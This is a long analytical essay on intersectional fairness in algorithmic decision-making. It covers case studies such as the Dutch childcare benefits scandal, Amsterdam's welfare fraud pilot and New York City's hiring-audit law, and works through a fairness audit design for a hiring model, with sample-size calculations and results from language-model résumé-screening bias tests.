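To support the second premise, Narayanan imagines that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. People could still ask whether a state may jail someone for a crime they have not committed. He also considers hiring tools that work no better than a random number generator. These tools might have no racial or gender disparity, but applicants would still have to perform for a machine to get a job. Employers use such tools mainly for lower-paid jobs, such as those in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the engineers who build them. The burden therefore falls mostly on poorer people, which no metric for a single tool would reveal.

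The Kentucky case is good evidence for the third premise, but the second is too strong. If the imaginary county keeps its policy and a developer halves group A's false positive rate, 60 fewer people go to jail needlessly. Narayanan himself lists a few cases where treating the problem as a discriminatory algorithm did some good. Facebook changed how it delivers ads, Amazon abandoned a biased CV-screening tool, and British police altered a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. His textbook warned that a fairness metric is at best a diagnostic and that developers should never treat one as a constraint, but it also called equal error rates a meaningful metric, and a statistic couldn't help diagnose unfairness if it had no bearing on fairness.

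Philosophers disagree about how closely statistical measures are connected to fairness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Brian Hedden thinks that calibration within each group is necessary for fairness. If he is right, the category claim is false. Deborah Hellman holds the weaker view that unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives are evidence of unfairness but don't constitute it.

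The category claim also fits some tools better than others. The encyclopedia distinguishes algorithms that help to allocate benefits and burdens from those that perform a task, such as recognising a phone's owner. A threshold, a judge's decision and an appeal may all come between a risk score and jail. But if a phone doesn't recognise its owner because she has darker skin, the error harms her without any further decision.

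### Division of labour, enforcement and disagreement

A developer might reply that her job is to build a good model and that she can't reform the courts or the housing market. Kong agrees that ending oppression isn't the responsibility of computer scientists alone. But she thinks the effects of their work oblige them to be careful, and she wants them to work with other disciplines and with the people involved, including defendants, prisoners, social workers and judges. Her answer doesn't specify how much developers are obliged to do.

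A simpler reply is that the insufficiency claim is about what fairness requires, and different people can be responsible for different parts of it. In the imaginary county, officials set the threshold and decide whether to pay for lawyers. The developer could do excellent work and the county could still use it to treat people unfairly. She still has some responsibility, because she can influence what the model predicts and may be able to refuse customers who would misuse it.

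A regulator might object that strong fairness is impossible to enforce. An inspector can check a selection rate against the four-fifths rule, but can't check whether a company has challenged oppression. Narayanan acknowledges that metrics have practical appeal because they fit existing discrimination law, and because bias is easier to quantify in one central system than in thousands of scattered human decisions. The companies and governments in his success stories acted only after public scrutiny or legal pressure.

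However, legal standards don't have to compare groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, American constitutional law mostly uses the equal protection clause for complaints of unequal treatment, and the due process clause for complaints that a person was treated worse than anyone should be. A court can check whether a defendant had a hearing without knowing any group's error rate. The need for enforcement is a reason to prefer precise duties to vague ones, but a duty to hold hearings is as precise as a limit on the gap between groups. The duty to hold hearings may be harder to win, since Narayanan finds that organisations resist appeals more than fixing disparities. Appeals need human staff, and organisations often automate to save that expense.

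People also disagree about what justice demands. In 2016, reporters found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in areas where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for cost and efficiency. Narayanan thinks the result was unjust because it perpetuated old inequalities, but he doubts that scholars can determine how much of the country's past injustice one company must repair. Using a metric doesn't avoid this disagreement, because someone must still decide how large a gap between groups to allow.

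Narayanan would leave such questions to democratic politics, and he criticises fairness researchers for doing little to persuade a public that mostly dislikes redistribution. Leaving them to voters is particularly risky for small intersectional groups, which have few votes. But people can often agree that something is wrong without agreeing on a theory of justice. For example, opponents of redistribution might still accept that a defendant who can't afford a lawyer should have a fair hearing.

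### Whether structural advice tells anyone what to do

Critics of structural approaches complain that they give no practical guidance, whereas a metric at least gives a developer something to aim for. Sahlgren (2023), in *Using Fairness Metrics as Decision-Making Procedures*, examines whether metrics really do better. He adapts an account by Richard North, on which a principle guides action if the people it applies to can use it to decide what to do. Sahlgren derives seven conditions for a fairness metric:

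- It tracks whatever makes a model unfair.
- It gives identical models the same verdict.
- It classes each model as permissible, impermissible or required, and ranks the available models accordingly.
- It covers a clear and broad enough range of models and uses.
- Its advice fits the facts.
- Its users can know that it applies to them.
- Its users have the knowledge, skills and resources to apply it.

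Most metrics can't guide action on their own, because a formula doesn't determine which groups matter. Many also can't be used to judge a model fair or unfair until someone chooses a limit, such as the γ in Kearns and colleagues' weighted gap. A developer who uses two metrics also needs a rule for when they conflict. Sahlgren concludes that a purely formal metric guides action only when its users combine it with a substantive view of fairness.

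"Make society fairer" does even worse by these conditions. Officials in the imaginary county couldn't use it to decide what to do with defendants who have medium scores. "Provide a free lawyer at every detention hearing" does much better, since officials know whom it applies to and when they have complied. The complaint is justified when structural critics offer only general aims, but it doesn't apply to specific reforms.

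### Fairness and the rest of justice

If fairness required an end to oppression, no lender in an unjust society could be fair, so the word would no longer distinguish a lender that discriminates from one that doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some people use "fairness" only for comparisons between people, and "justice" for what each person is owed regardless of how others are treated. In that usage, a judge who denies parole to everyone is unjust but not unfair.

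The choice between the words "fairness" and "justice" affects the argument. Several of the critics' best examples, including the parole judge and the random hiring tool, show that equal statistics don't guarantee justice. Someone who uses "fairness" in the narrow sense could accept all these examples and still believe that equal statistics guarantee fairness.

The insufficiency claim survives this objection because it also holds for comparisons between groups. Suppose 1,000 people in each group would not reoffend and the county's tool wrongly flags 100 in each, so its false positive rate is 10% for both. If defendants have to pay for their own lawyers, as before, hearings free 5 of the 100 in group A and 25 of the 100 in group B. That leaves 95 people from group A and 75 from group B in jail needlessly. An advocate of parity would object to that gap, but no statistic of the model could reveal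 it.

Of the three claims, only this one is both defensible and important. The measurement claim is true, but few people dispute it, and the category claim goes too far. Anyone who wants groups to receive equal treatment has to examine the process around a model and be willing to change it, even if they reject Kong's view that algorithms should also make society fairer.

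## Institutional and social measures, and the evidence on them

Critics of subgroup metrics have proposed changes to who designs a model, who can challenge its results and how institutions decide whether to use it. Most of these recommendations are based on the opinions of researchers and developers, who have rarely checked whether such changes help the people the model is used to assess. The more useful evidence comes from a few cases in which a government or company had to change its practices.

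### Recommendations for developers

Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, looked for advice that developers could act on. They started with 268 papers mentioning intersectionality from two AI ethics conferences and kept the 63 that treated it as more than a comparison of subgroups. They extracted 206 recommendations from these papers and grouped them into five themes: working with other disciplines, reflecting on the team's own position, sharing control with affected communities, analysing power and social context, and questioning the data and metrics.

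Suppose a city wants a tool that picks out suspicious welfare claims. Under the five themes, developers would ask lawyers, social workers and caseworkers to help define the problem before anyone discusses data. The team would write down its members' backgrounds and whose views it lacks. It would pay welfare claimants to take part from the start, and agree with them on how much control they have. Together they would work out who benefits from the tool, who might suffer and who can object. Before choosing a metric, they would ask whether AI suits the problem at all, which Vethman and colleagues call the zero question.

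Some of the advice concerns what happens after a system makes a mistake. Vethman and colleagues describe research on borrowers in India, for whom a technical form of accountability didn't work. People may be too ashamed to complain alone, or may suffer for doing so, so the researchers proposed collective, anonymous complaints. An outsider could check whether a lender allows these and how many succeed, but would find it much harder to check whether a team has reflected enough on its position in society.

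Vethman and colleagues discussed drafts of the recommendations in a workshop with 27 people at a Dutch research institute. The participants found them useful for explaining why intersectionality matters, but expected their workplaces to make them hard to apply. They said that most projects try to do as much as possible with the available data, that clients often trust numbers more than interviews, and that funding sometimes requires an AI solution whatever the problem. Other participants were afraid of making mistakes and wanted a checklist. One asked how anyone could check so many intersections, so the broader approach had not removed that difficulty.

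The survey is weak evidence that the recommendations work. All 27 participants worked at the same institute and had chosen to attend, and the survey asked how important, understandable and practical they found the ideas. Vethman and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested the recommendations against the priorities of activists or people affected by AI.

### Ten requirements, including the option of not using a model

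Mirsch and colleagues extend Green's idea of substantive fairness with ten "desiderata", which they regard as minimum requirements. The table gives an example of each.

| Requirement | What a team might do |
|---|---|
| Question whether the decision process is neutral | Ask whether an employer overlooks skills that people gained as unpaid carers |
| State the developers' own social position | Publish a statement with the model's documentation |
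| Name oppression precisely | Write about racism or sexism instead of "bias" |
| Question the social categories | Record who defined "disability" in the data and what the label leaves out |
| Don't rank forms of oppression | Choose groups for their situation, not because they have the most data |
| Map who has power | Trace who owns the data and who bears the consequences |
| Expect small changes to affect groups differently | Follow people's outcomes over time |
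| Match the system's purpose to its setting and effects | Consider alternatives that don't use machine learning |
| Examine privilege as well as disadvantage | Check whether the model overestimates advantaged groups |
| Look for ways in which algorithms can help | Search delivery data for neighbourhoods that a company neglects |

Several of these requirements call for more measurement. Mirsch and colleagues describe a labour market programme that allocated its places fairly by the chosen criterion. Unemployment still didn't fall, because the model underestimated women's risk of long-term unemployment. An auditor who looked only at the allocation would have missed the problem.

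Other requirements are hard to reconcile with measurement. Mirsch and colleagues warn that collecting more data on marginalised people can expose them to surveillance, and they want communities to be able to refuse. Surveillance is a serious concern for undocumented migrants, for example. But if people in a small group refuse, the auditor's margin of error for that group stays wide. In that case, Mirsch and colleagues would redesign the system so that it doesn't need vulnerable people's data. They also tell auditors not to rank oppressions, yet an auditor with a limited budget still has to examine some groups before others.

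Their most drastic option is non-deployment, which means deciding not to use a model. They consider it necessary when the foreseeable harm comes mainly from social conditions that the system can't fix, or when reducing the harm would take resources that no change to the algorithm could provide. But someone still has to make the decisions the model would have made. If a city gives up a biased tool, its caseworkers will choose whom to investigate, and they may be more or less biased than the tool.

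Mirsch and colleagues say their requirements are often complex and costly to meet, and they leave feasibility studies and real cases to future work.

### Tools designed with activists

In *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML*, Suresh, Movva and colleagues (2022) applied such ideas from the start of a project. They worked with activists who record feminicide, the killing of women and girls because of their gender. Official records of these killings are incomplete and seldom updated, so activists search the news and keep their own records. The researchers and activists designed datasets and models together to support that work. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes two AI tools from the wider collaboration, which help activists filter news reports and record cases.

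This project also used subgroups, but to decide which models to build. A model trained on every reported feminicide might work well on average and still miss many killings of Black or Indigenous women, so Suresh and colleagues built models that focus on particular intersectional identities instead of the statistical majority. The activists helped decide which cases mattered and whether the results were useful.

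Participants' opinions are better evidence here than in the Dutch workshop, because the activists are the people who use the tools. But helping activists find cases is not the same as preventing killings. The approach may also be harder to copy in hiring or welfare, where the organisation that pays for a model often has different interests from the people assessed with it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

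Vethman and colleagues report that the Dutch tax authority unfairly targeted 26,000 families for childcare benefit fraud and disproportionately harmed people with dual nationality, among others. The authority scored applications for risk with a model that treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials who reviewed the high-risk applications received no explanation of the scores.

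An audit of the model could have revealed unequal treatment by nationality. But much of the financial damage came from what the authority did after selecting a family. It interpreted the law as all or nothing, so parents who could not account for a small part of their costs might have to repay the whole allowance. It also denied ordinary payment plans to parents whom it accused of intent or gross negligence.

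Equal error rates would have spread these demands more evenly between Dutch and foreign nationals without making them smaller. Even a perfectly accurate model would not have solved the problem, because a parent who had made a €500 mistake would still have faced the full bill.

Parents could appeal, but this protected them less than supporters of appeal rights might expect. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing interpretation until October 2019, so a parent could get a hearing and still lose under a disproportionate rule. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 criticised the courts as well as ministers, parliament and the tax authority.

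Fairness metrics had little to do with how the scandal ended. Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament made it public. The court changed its interpretation, the government resigned in January 2021, and affected parents became entitled to at least €30,000 in compensation. The Dutch data protection authority also found that the tax authority had used nationality unlawfully. To reach that finding, it needed to know which data the tax authority had used and why, but it did not have to estimate an error rate for each subgroup.

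### Amsterdam's fraud pilot

Amsterdam tried to avoid repeating these mistakes when it developed Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for further investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in 2025. The developers had left gender, nationality and age out of the model's inputs. Before using the model, they tested it for bias and found that it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. Reweighting the training data reduced the gap in their tests.

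The correction did not hold when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city ended the pilot that November.

The bias tests exposed a problem that leaving out nationality had not prevented, and the later test showed that reweighting had failed to fix it. Without a live pilot, the city might have introduced the reweighted model believing it was fair.

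The city also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people who receive benefits. Members raised the zero question by objecting to the project itself, not just to its error rates, and they questioned whether the city should treat welfare applicants as suspects. The city went ahead anyway, and later stopped mainly because the pilot's results were poor.

Stopping the pilot protected later applicants from the model's errors, but it did not improve the process the model was supposed to replace, in which caseworkers decide whom to investigate. One pilot does not establish that no fair model was possible, but it suggests that a city should decide before a trial what results would make it stop.

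### What happened after Gender Shades

Measurement had more effect in the case of Gender Shades, the 2018 audit of commercial face analysis. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the test that August with the same portraits and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

| Company | Darker women, first audit | Darker women, August 2018 | Lighter men, August 2018 |
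|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

Microsoft and Face++ removed most of their errors on darker women, while IBM removed about half. The worst-case ratio would not have shown Microsoft's progress. Microsoft's error rate for lighter men was zero in both tests, so the ratio was also zero both times, even though the gap between darker women and lighter men fell from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5.

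Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, did much worse than the three companies it had. This suggests that naming companies in public put pressure on them, but it is not a controlled comparison. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits the first time, so they may have improved too. The audit also gave the named companies a specific target, and we can't separate the effect of measuring from the effect of publishing the results with these data.

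Companies later did more than reduce error rates. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in June 2020, and Amazon paused police use of its system the same month, during protests against police violence. In 2022 Microsoft said it would retire the feature that inferred gender from a face. Removing the feature helped non-binary people, whom even a more accurate choice between "male" and "female" would have mislabeled.

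### New York's compulsory audits

New York City requires this kind of publicity from employers. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers certain automated tools for hiring and promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an auditor has tested it within the past year and they have published a summary of the results. They must also notify candidates.

As Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) explain in *Auditing the Audits*, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects or, if the tool gives scores, the share that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each share by the highest one to get an impact ratio, as in the four-fifths rule. Employers must publish the ratios, but the law sets no minimum, so a tool that selected Black women at a tenth of the rate for white men could still comply.

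The audits cover sex, race or ethnicity, and the 14 intersectional subgroups formed by combining two sexes with seven racial or ethnic categories. The law doesn't require results for age, disability or pregnancy, so an audit can show a low selection rate for Black women without showing whether the rate differs for those over 50. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that attributes the law's narrow scope partly to industry lobbying.

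Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This rule handles small samples poorly, because the reliability of an estimate depends mostly on the number of people in a group, not their share of the data. Among 10,000 applicants, an auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 199, although the margin of error for its selection rate would be at most about seven percentage points. Among 150 applicants, the auditor would have to report a ratio for a group of three. In practice, the exemption often removed the ratios for Native Hawaiians, other Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives.

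Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice. Employers have wide discretion over whether the law covers their tool, so a missing audit doesn't prove that they broke it. An employer with an embarrassing result might decide that its tool is exempt, so the published results could look better than those of a typical tool.

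Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, had one. The published audits did not always test the employer's own use of the tool. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors can also use test data when there is too little real data. In one case, the auditor used a random number function to generate scores for imaginary applicants, so the results contained no information about how the tool treats people.

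Even so, the audits revealed disparities that a comparison by sex alone would have missed. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. Wright and colleagues found that 96% of the individual ratios in their smaller collection exceeded 0.8. The two results are compatible because an audit can contain more than 20 ratios. If each had an independent 4% chance of being low, over half of such audits would include at least one low ratio.

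Missing information makes these ratios less reliable. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditor left them out of the ratios. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.90. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45/120, or 37.5%, and their ratio would fall to 0.75. If the tool had selected them instead, the ratio would rise to 1.08.

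Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That case assumes the missing applicants all belong to one group, which the researchers accept is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the figure was 28%. For the smallest groups, even a few missing applicants could change the ratio to almost any value.

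Some companies advertised their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured no bias influenced its screening features, although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though demographic data were missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

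Enforcement was weak too. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which is responsible for the law, said in its *Advocacy Testimony Impact of Automation Intro 1066* that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, whereas DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

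DCWP has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm conducts bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.) The agency now has more money and staff, and algorithmic decisions are among its new commissioner's early priorities, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Stricter enforcement would probably lead more employers to publish audits, but Local Law 144 doesn't require them to change a tool with a low impact ratio. Neither *Null Compliance* nor *Auditing the Audits* measured whether the law had changed whom employers hire.

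## How to design a fairness evaluation in light of the objections

An audit under a law like Local Law 144 can produce a table of results without leading to any change. To avoid that, an evaluator has to make several decisions before computing anything. For example, imagine a company that receives 20,000 applications a year for customer service jobs. A model reads each application and either recommends an interview or rejects the applicant.

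### What the result can change

Before testing, the company writes down which results would make it stop using the model and who would decide. It gives its head of recruitment the authority to switch off automatic rejections, and sets aside money for people to read applications while they are off. Without that money, managers would have a strong reason to explain away a bad result.

How the company uses the model also determines what the auditor should test. Its recruiters never see rejected applications, so the model's rejections are effectively final. If recruiters reviewed them, the auditor would need to test the decisions made after that review.

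The model also has to perform its task well. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tests fairness together with validity, meaning a model's ability to identify the better candidate from job-relevant qualifications. Requiring a minimum accuracy for every subgroup partly covers both fairness and validity.

### Which subgroups to test

The company crosses gender, race (Black or white) and age (under 40, or 40 and over) to get eight subgroups. A real company would also need to include Asian and Hispanic applicants, for a total of 16 subgroups.

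Federal law covers all three attributes, and there is some evidence of harm. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday must face a class action alleging that its screening tools discriminate against Black applicants, women and older workers.

The company then talks to rejected applicants and a local employment charity, who say that people who have taken years off to care for relatives rarely get interviews. The auditor therefore also records career breaks, although they aren't a demographic category.

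How finely to divide people is partly an empirical question. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky tested it in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022), using 2018 census data from California. They compared an ordinary neural network with five methods for making models fairer. In training, they labelled Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders as one group, two groups or more than ten, such as Hmong and Cambodian. With each labelling, they measured the largest gap in true positive rates between the detailed groups.

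Training on the most detailed labels did not always give the smallest gap. For predicting long journeys to work, the smallest gap from any method was three percentage points, which Kearns and colleagues' method achieved with only two groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that models may overfit small groups, or that some groups are similar enough to benefit from sharing data.

They also tried three ways of handling people who chose "Other" as their race: keeping them as a separate group, moving each person to the racial group of the most similar person in the data, and leaving them out of training. Keeping them separate usually worked best for predicting employment, but no approach was always best for predicting income.

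Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should use both knowledge of the setting and experiments to choose training categories. For evaluation, they recommend reporting results for the most detailed groups available, with error bars, alongside results for larger groups. So the company's developers may merge categories when they train the model, but the company's auditor should still test the groups separately.

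### Whether the label is sound

The developers used promotion records to train the model to predict which applicants would later be promoted. The auditor can't measure accuracy against those records, because promotions depend partly on managers' prejudices and rejected applicants have no record.

The company therefore creates a new label. It draws a random sample of applicants from each subgroup, including people the model rejected, and pays them to take a work test. Two assessors mark the results against written requirements, without knowing the applicants' names or the model's recommendations. The model is correct if it recommended someone who passed or rejected someone who failed.

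This label can be wrong too. Suppose the assessors misjudge 10% of the people in one subgroup, and their mistakes are unrelated to the model's. A model that is really 90% accurate will agree with them only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so it will seem to serve that subgroup badly. If the model and the assessors share a prejudice, the model will look more accurate than it is. Checking how often the two assessors agree within each subgroup would reveal careless marking but not a shared prejudice.

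### Equality or sufficiency

The company requires at least 85% accuracy for every subgroup, about what its own recruiters achieved on the same test. This sufficiency standard is equally high for all groups, so it satisfies Minimal Justice, and the company can't meet it by making the model less accurate for white men.

But a model could pass with 99% accuracy for white men and 86% for Black women. So the company also asks its developers to explain any gap of more than five points, though such a gap doesn't automatically fail the model.

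Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally, even though a wrongly rejected applicant loses the chance of a job and a wrongly recommended one takes up the company's time with an interview. Requiring a minimum true positive rate (the share of capable applicants whom the model recommends) would reflect the applicants' interests better, but it needs more data.

### How much data the audit needs

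The company uses Himmelreich and colleagues' pessimistic test, so the lower confidence bound has to reach 85%. Suppose the true accuracy is 90%. With n people, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1)/√n, or 0.3/√n. A subgroup with a measured accuracy of exactly 90% passes if

1.645 × 0.3/√n ≤ 0.05

which requires about 97 people. But the measured accuracy will be below 90% about half the time, so 97 people give the model only an even chance of passing for that subgroup. Its chance of passing for all eight would be one in 256.

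For a 90% chance of passing for all eight, the model needs a 98.7% chance for each, because 0.987 multiplied by itself eight times is about 0.9. On a bell curve, that adds 2.22 standard errors to the 1.645:

n = ((1.645 + 2.22) × 0.3/0.05)² ≈ 540

The audit therefore needs about 4,300 people in total. Using the Wilson interval would raise the requirement from 97 to about 140 people for an even chance in one subgroup, and from 540 to about 630 people per subgroup for the full audit.

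Adding attributes raises the total quickly, mainly because there are more subgroups to fill.

| Two-valued attributes | Subgroups | People per subgroup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 540 | 4,300 |
| 4 | 16 | 613 | 9,800 |
| 5 | 32 | 685 | 21,900 |
| 6 | 64 | 757 | 48,400 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,033 | 1.06 million |

These totals assume that the auditor can recruit the same number of people from each subgroup. If Black women aged 40 and over are 2% of applicants, a simple random sample would need 27,000 people to include 540 of them. Even if the company invited all of these women and they all agreed to take the test, it would need 16 months of applications to reach 540.

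Other standards require larger samples. If 40% of applicants can do the job, checking a minimum true positive rate requires testing 1,350 people per subgroup to find 540 capable ones. Under an equality standard, the auditor needs about 390 people in each of two subgroups for an even chance of showing that their accuracies are within five points of each other when both are really 90%. With eight subgroups, there are 28 pairs to compare.

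Auditing a more accurate model requires less data. If the model's true accuracy were 95%, about 115 people per subgroup would be enough for the full audit, even with the Wilson interval.

An auditor who can't find enough people in one subgroup might borrow information from similar ones. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this idea for training. They trained each model on one group, keeping the number of people the same across groups, and tested it on Black women. Each score is the percentage chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would score 50.

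| Task | Trained on Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 75 | 77 | 75 | 76 |
| Public health coverage | 74 | 71 | 73 | 72 |
| Travel time | 67 | 63 | 64 | 59 |

For income, the training group hardly mattered. For health coverage, a mixture of data from white women and Black men worked almost as well as data that included Black women. For travel time, including Black women seemed to help, though the results were noisy. Borrowing data from other groups therefore works better for some tasks than others, and the researchers needed data on Black women to find out which.

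### The risks of collecting demographic data

The audit also requires the company to know each applicant's race, gender and age. Andrus and Villeneuve compare three ways to obtain such data in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness*. Asking people gives them the most control and probably the most accurate answers, but many decline. Paying someone to label photographs or records can fill the gaps, but less accurately, and some attributes, such as sexuality, aren't visible. Statistical inference is cheap, but a common American method that uses surnames and postcodes has only six racial categories, so it can't distinguish Hmong from Japanese applicants.

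Errors in these data can hide a failure. Suppose the model is 83% accurate for older Black women and 93% accurate for everyone else. If 30% of the people inferred to be older Black women belong to other groups, the measured accuracy will be about 86%, and the model will appear to meet the standard. Collecting more data with the same errors would only make the auditor more confident in this wrong estimate.

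Even accurate self-reports may not be what the auditor needs. Andrus and Villeneuve point out that some discrimination depends on the race others perceive, which can differ from the race people choose on a form.

The data can also harm the people they describe. Government agencies increasingly request data from companies, and Andrus and Villeneuve warn that details such as country of birth can help officials infer who lacks legal immigration status. Removing names doesn't always prevent others from identifying the people in the data.

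Organisations may also reuse data for a purpose nobody agreed to. The US government built a tool called PATTERN to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide rehabilitation. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it to choose which prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic. People who expect misuse may stop sharing their data. After users of the dating app Grindr learned that it had passed their HIV status to analytics firms, far fewer of them disclosed it.

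The company can reduce these risks by asking for the data only after making its decision, explaining the purpose, storing the answers where recruiters can't see them, and deleting them after the audit. It can also make answering optional and report how many people declined. If a community doesn't want to be counted, Andrus and Villeneuve suggest small studies and qualitative methods, which can also reveal unequal treatment.

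### What to report

Suppose the company tests 540 people in each subgroup. In the table, each end of the range is a 95% confidence bound, and a subgroup is unresolved if its range extends to both sides of 85%.

| Subgroup | Correct decisions | Accuracy | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men under 40 | 502 | 93.0% | 91.2–94.8% | Pass |
| White men 40 and over | 494 | 91.5% | 89.5–93.5% | Pass |
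| White women under 40 | 497 | 92.0% | 90.1–94.0% | Pass |
| White women 40 and over | 486 | 90.0% | 87.9–92.1% | Pass |
| Black men under 40 | 481 | 89.1% | 86.9–91.3% | Pass |
| Black men 40 and over | 464 | 85.9% | 83.5–88.4% | Unresolved |
| Black women under 40 | 484 | 89.6% | 87.5–91.8% | Pass |
| Black women 40 and over | 430 | 79.6% | 76.8–82.5% | Fail |

An auditor who checked one attribute at a time would have measured at least 86% accuracy for every group. The failure for older Black women remains statistically significant after correcting for testing eight subgroups. Among applicants aged 40 and over, accuracy for Black women is 4.8 points lower than expected from the separate gaps for race and gender, with a margin of error of 5.7 points, so the company can't tell whether the problem is specific to the combination. It doesn't need to know that before acting.

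A single summary score would lose most of this information. Wang and colleagues give the example of three groups with true positive rates of 10%, 20% and 80%. If the middle group's rate rose to 60%, the largest gap between groups would still be 70 points.

They also recommend reporting how the groups rank. On the income data, an ordinary model's largest gap among four groups defined by race and gender was 13.9 points. Reweighting the training data cut the gap to 2.8 points, but the group with the fewest high earners still ranked below the group with the most (an average rank of 3.0, compared with 1.6). If many employers' models put the same group slightly behind, the small disadvantages can add up across a person's job applications.

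With people grouped by race and disability, the order of the groups' true positive rates significantly matched the order of their actual shares of high earners for five of the six methods. The two measures also favoured different methods, since Kearns and colleagues' method had the smallest gap but reweighting preserved the existing order least. Ranks ignore the size of a gap, however, so an auditor should report them alongside the rates.

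### What follows a failure

The head of recruitment now switches off automatic rejections for everyone. Switching them off only for older Black women would mean treating applicants differently by race.

The auditor then examines the model's 110 mistakes about these women and finds that 92 were rejections of people who passed the work test. Most of the 92 had taken a long career break, as the charity had warned. The model had learned to favour unbroken employment because people with that history had won more promotions. The company offers the 92 women interviews, has recruiters reread other recently rejected applications from people with career breaks, and asks the developers to remove the model's penalty for those breaks.

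The new model needs a test on new people, because the developers have now learned from the first sample. Finding another 540 older Black women would take 16 months. If the change raised the model's accuracy to 95%, about 115 might be enough, and finding them would take less than four months. Recruiters read the applications until the model passes, and the company drops it if it hasn't passed by an agreed date.

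The company also needs to decide what to do about the unresolved result for older Black men. If the model's true accuracy for them is 85.9%, the company would need to test it on about 3,800 of them for the model to have an even chance of passing. Improving the model would probably be quicker than collecting that much data.

### Testing language models with generated applications

Many employers could avoid this shortage of people by testing with invented applicants. Researchers already test language models this way, by changing the names on otherwise similar applications.

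*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) is a first-hand account of one such audit, in which five language models scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned work experience, education and skills, and used names to signal race and gender. The table shows GPT-3.5 Turbo's average scores relative to its average for white men.

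| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | +0.22 |
| Black | −0.30 | +0.38 |

A comparison by race alone would have found Black candidates only 0.07 points behind white candidates, because the higher scores for Black women nearly offset the lower scores for Black men. If an employer accepted everyone with at least 80 points, about 35% of candidates would pass. Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than similar white men, and Black women 1.7 percentage points more likely. Most of the five models gave Black men lower scores than white men.

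Those models are now old, and Gao and colleagues found that the direction of bias can change between versions. They gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name suggested a Black or a white applicant. The only model from 2023 favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. None of the later models significantly favoured white names, and several favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. A company that changes its model therefore needs a new audit. Gao and colleagues reported results for race and gender separately, so their results don't show whether Black men fared differently from Black women.

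Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models in hiring, lending and medical triage. They put 40 names, five for each of eight combinations of race and gender, on 12 profiles in each field. The models rated applications, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked applicants in groups of four. Across 40,726 requests, none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. In hiring, Black and white applicants' chances of making the shortlist differed by 0.2 percentage points.

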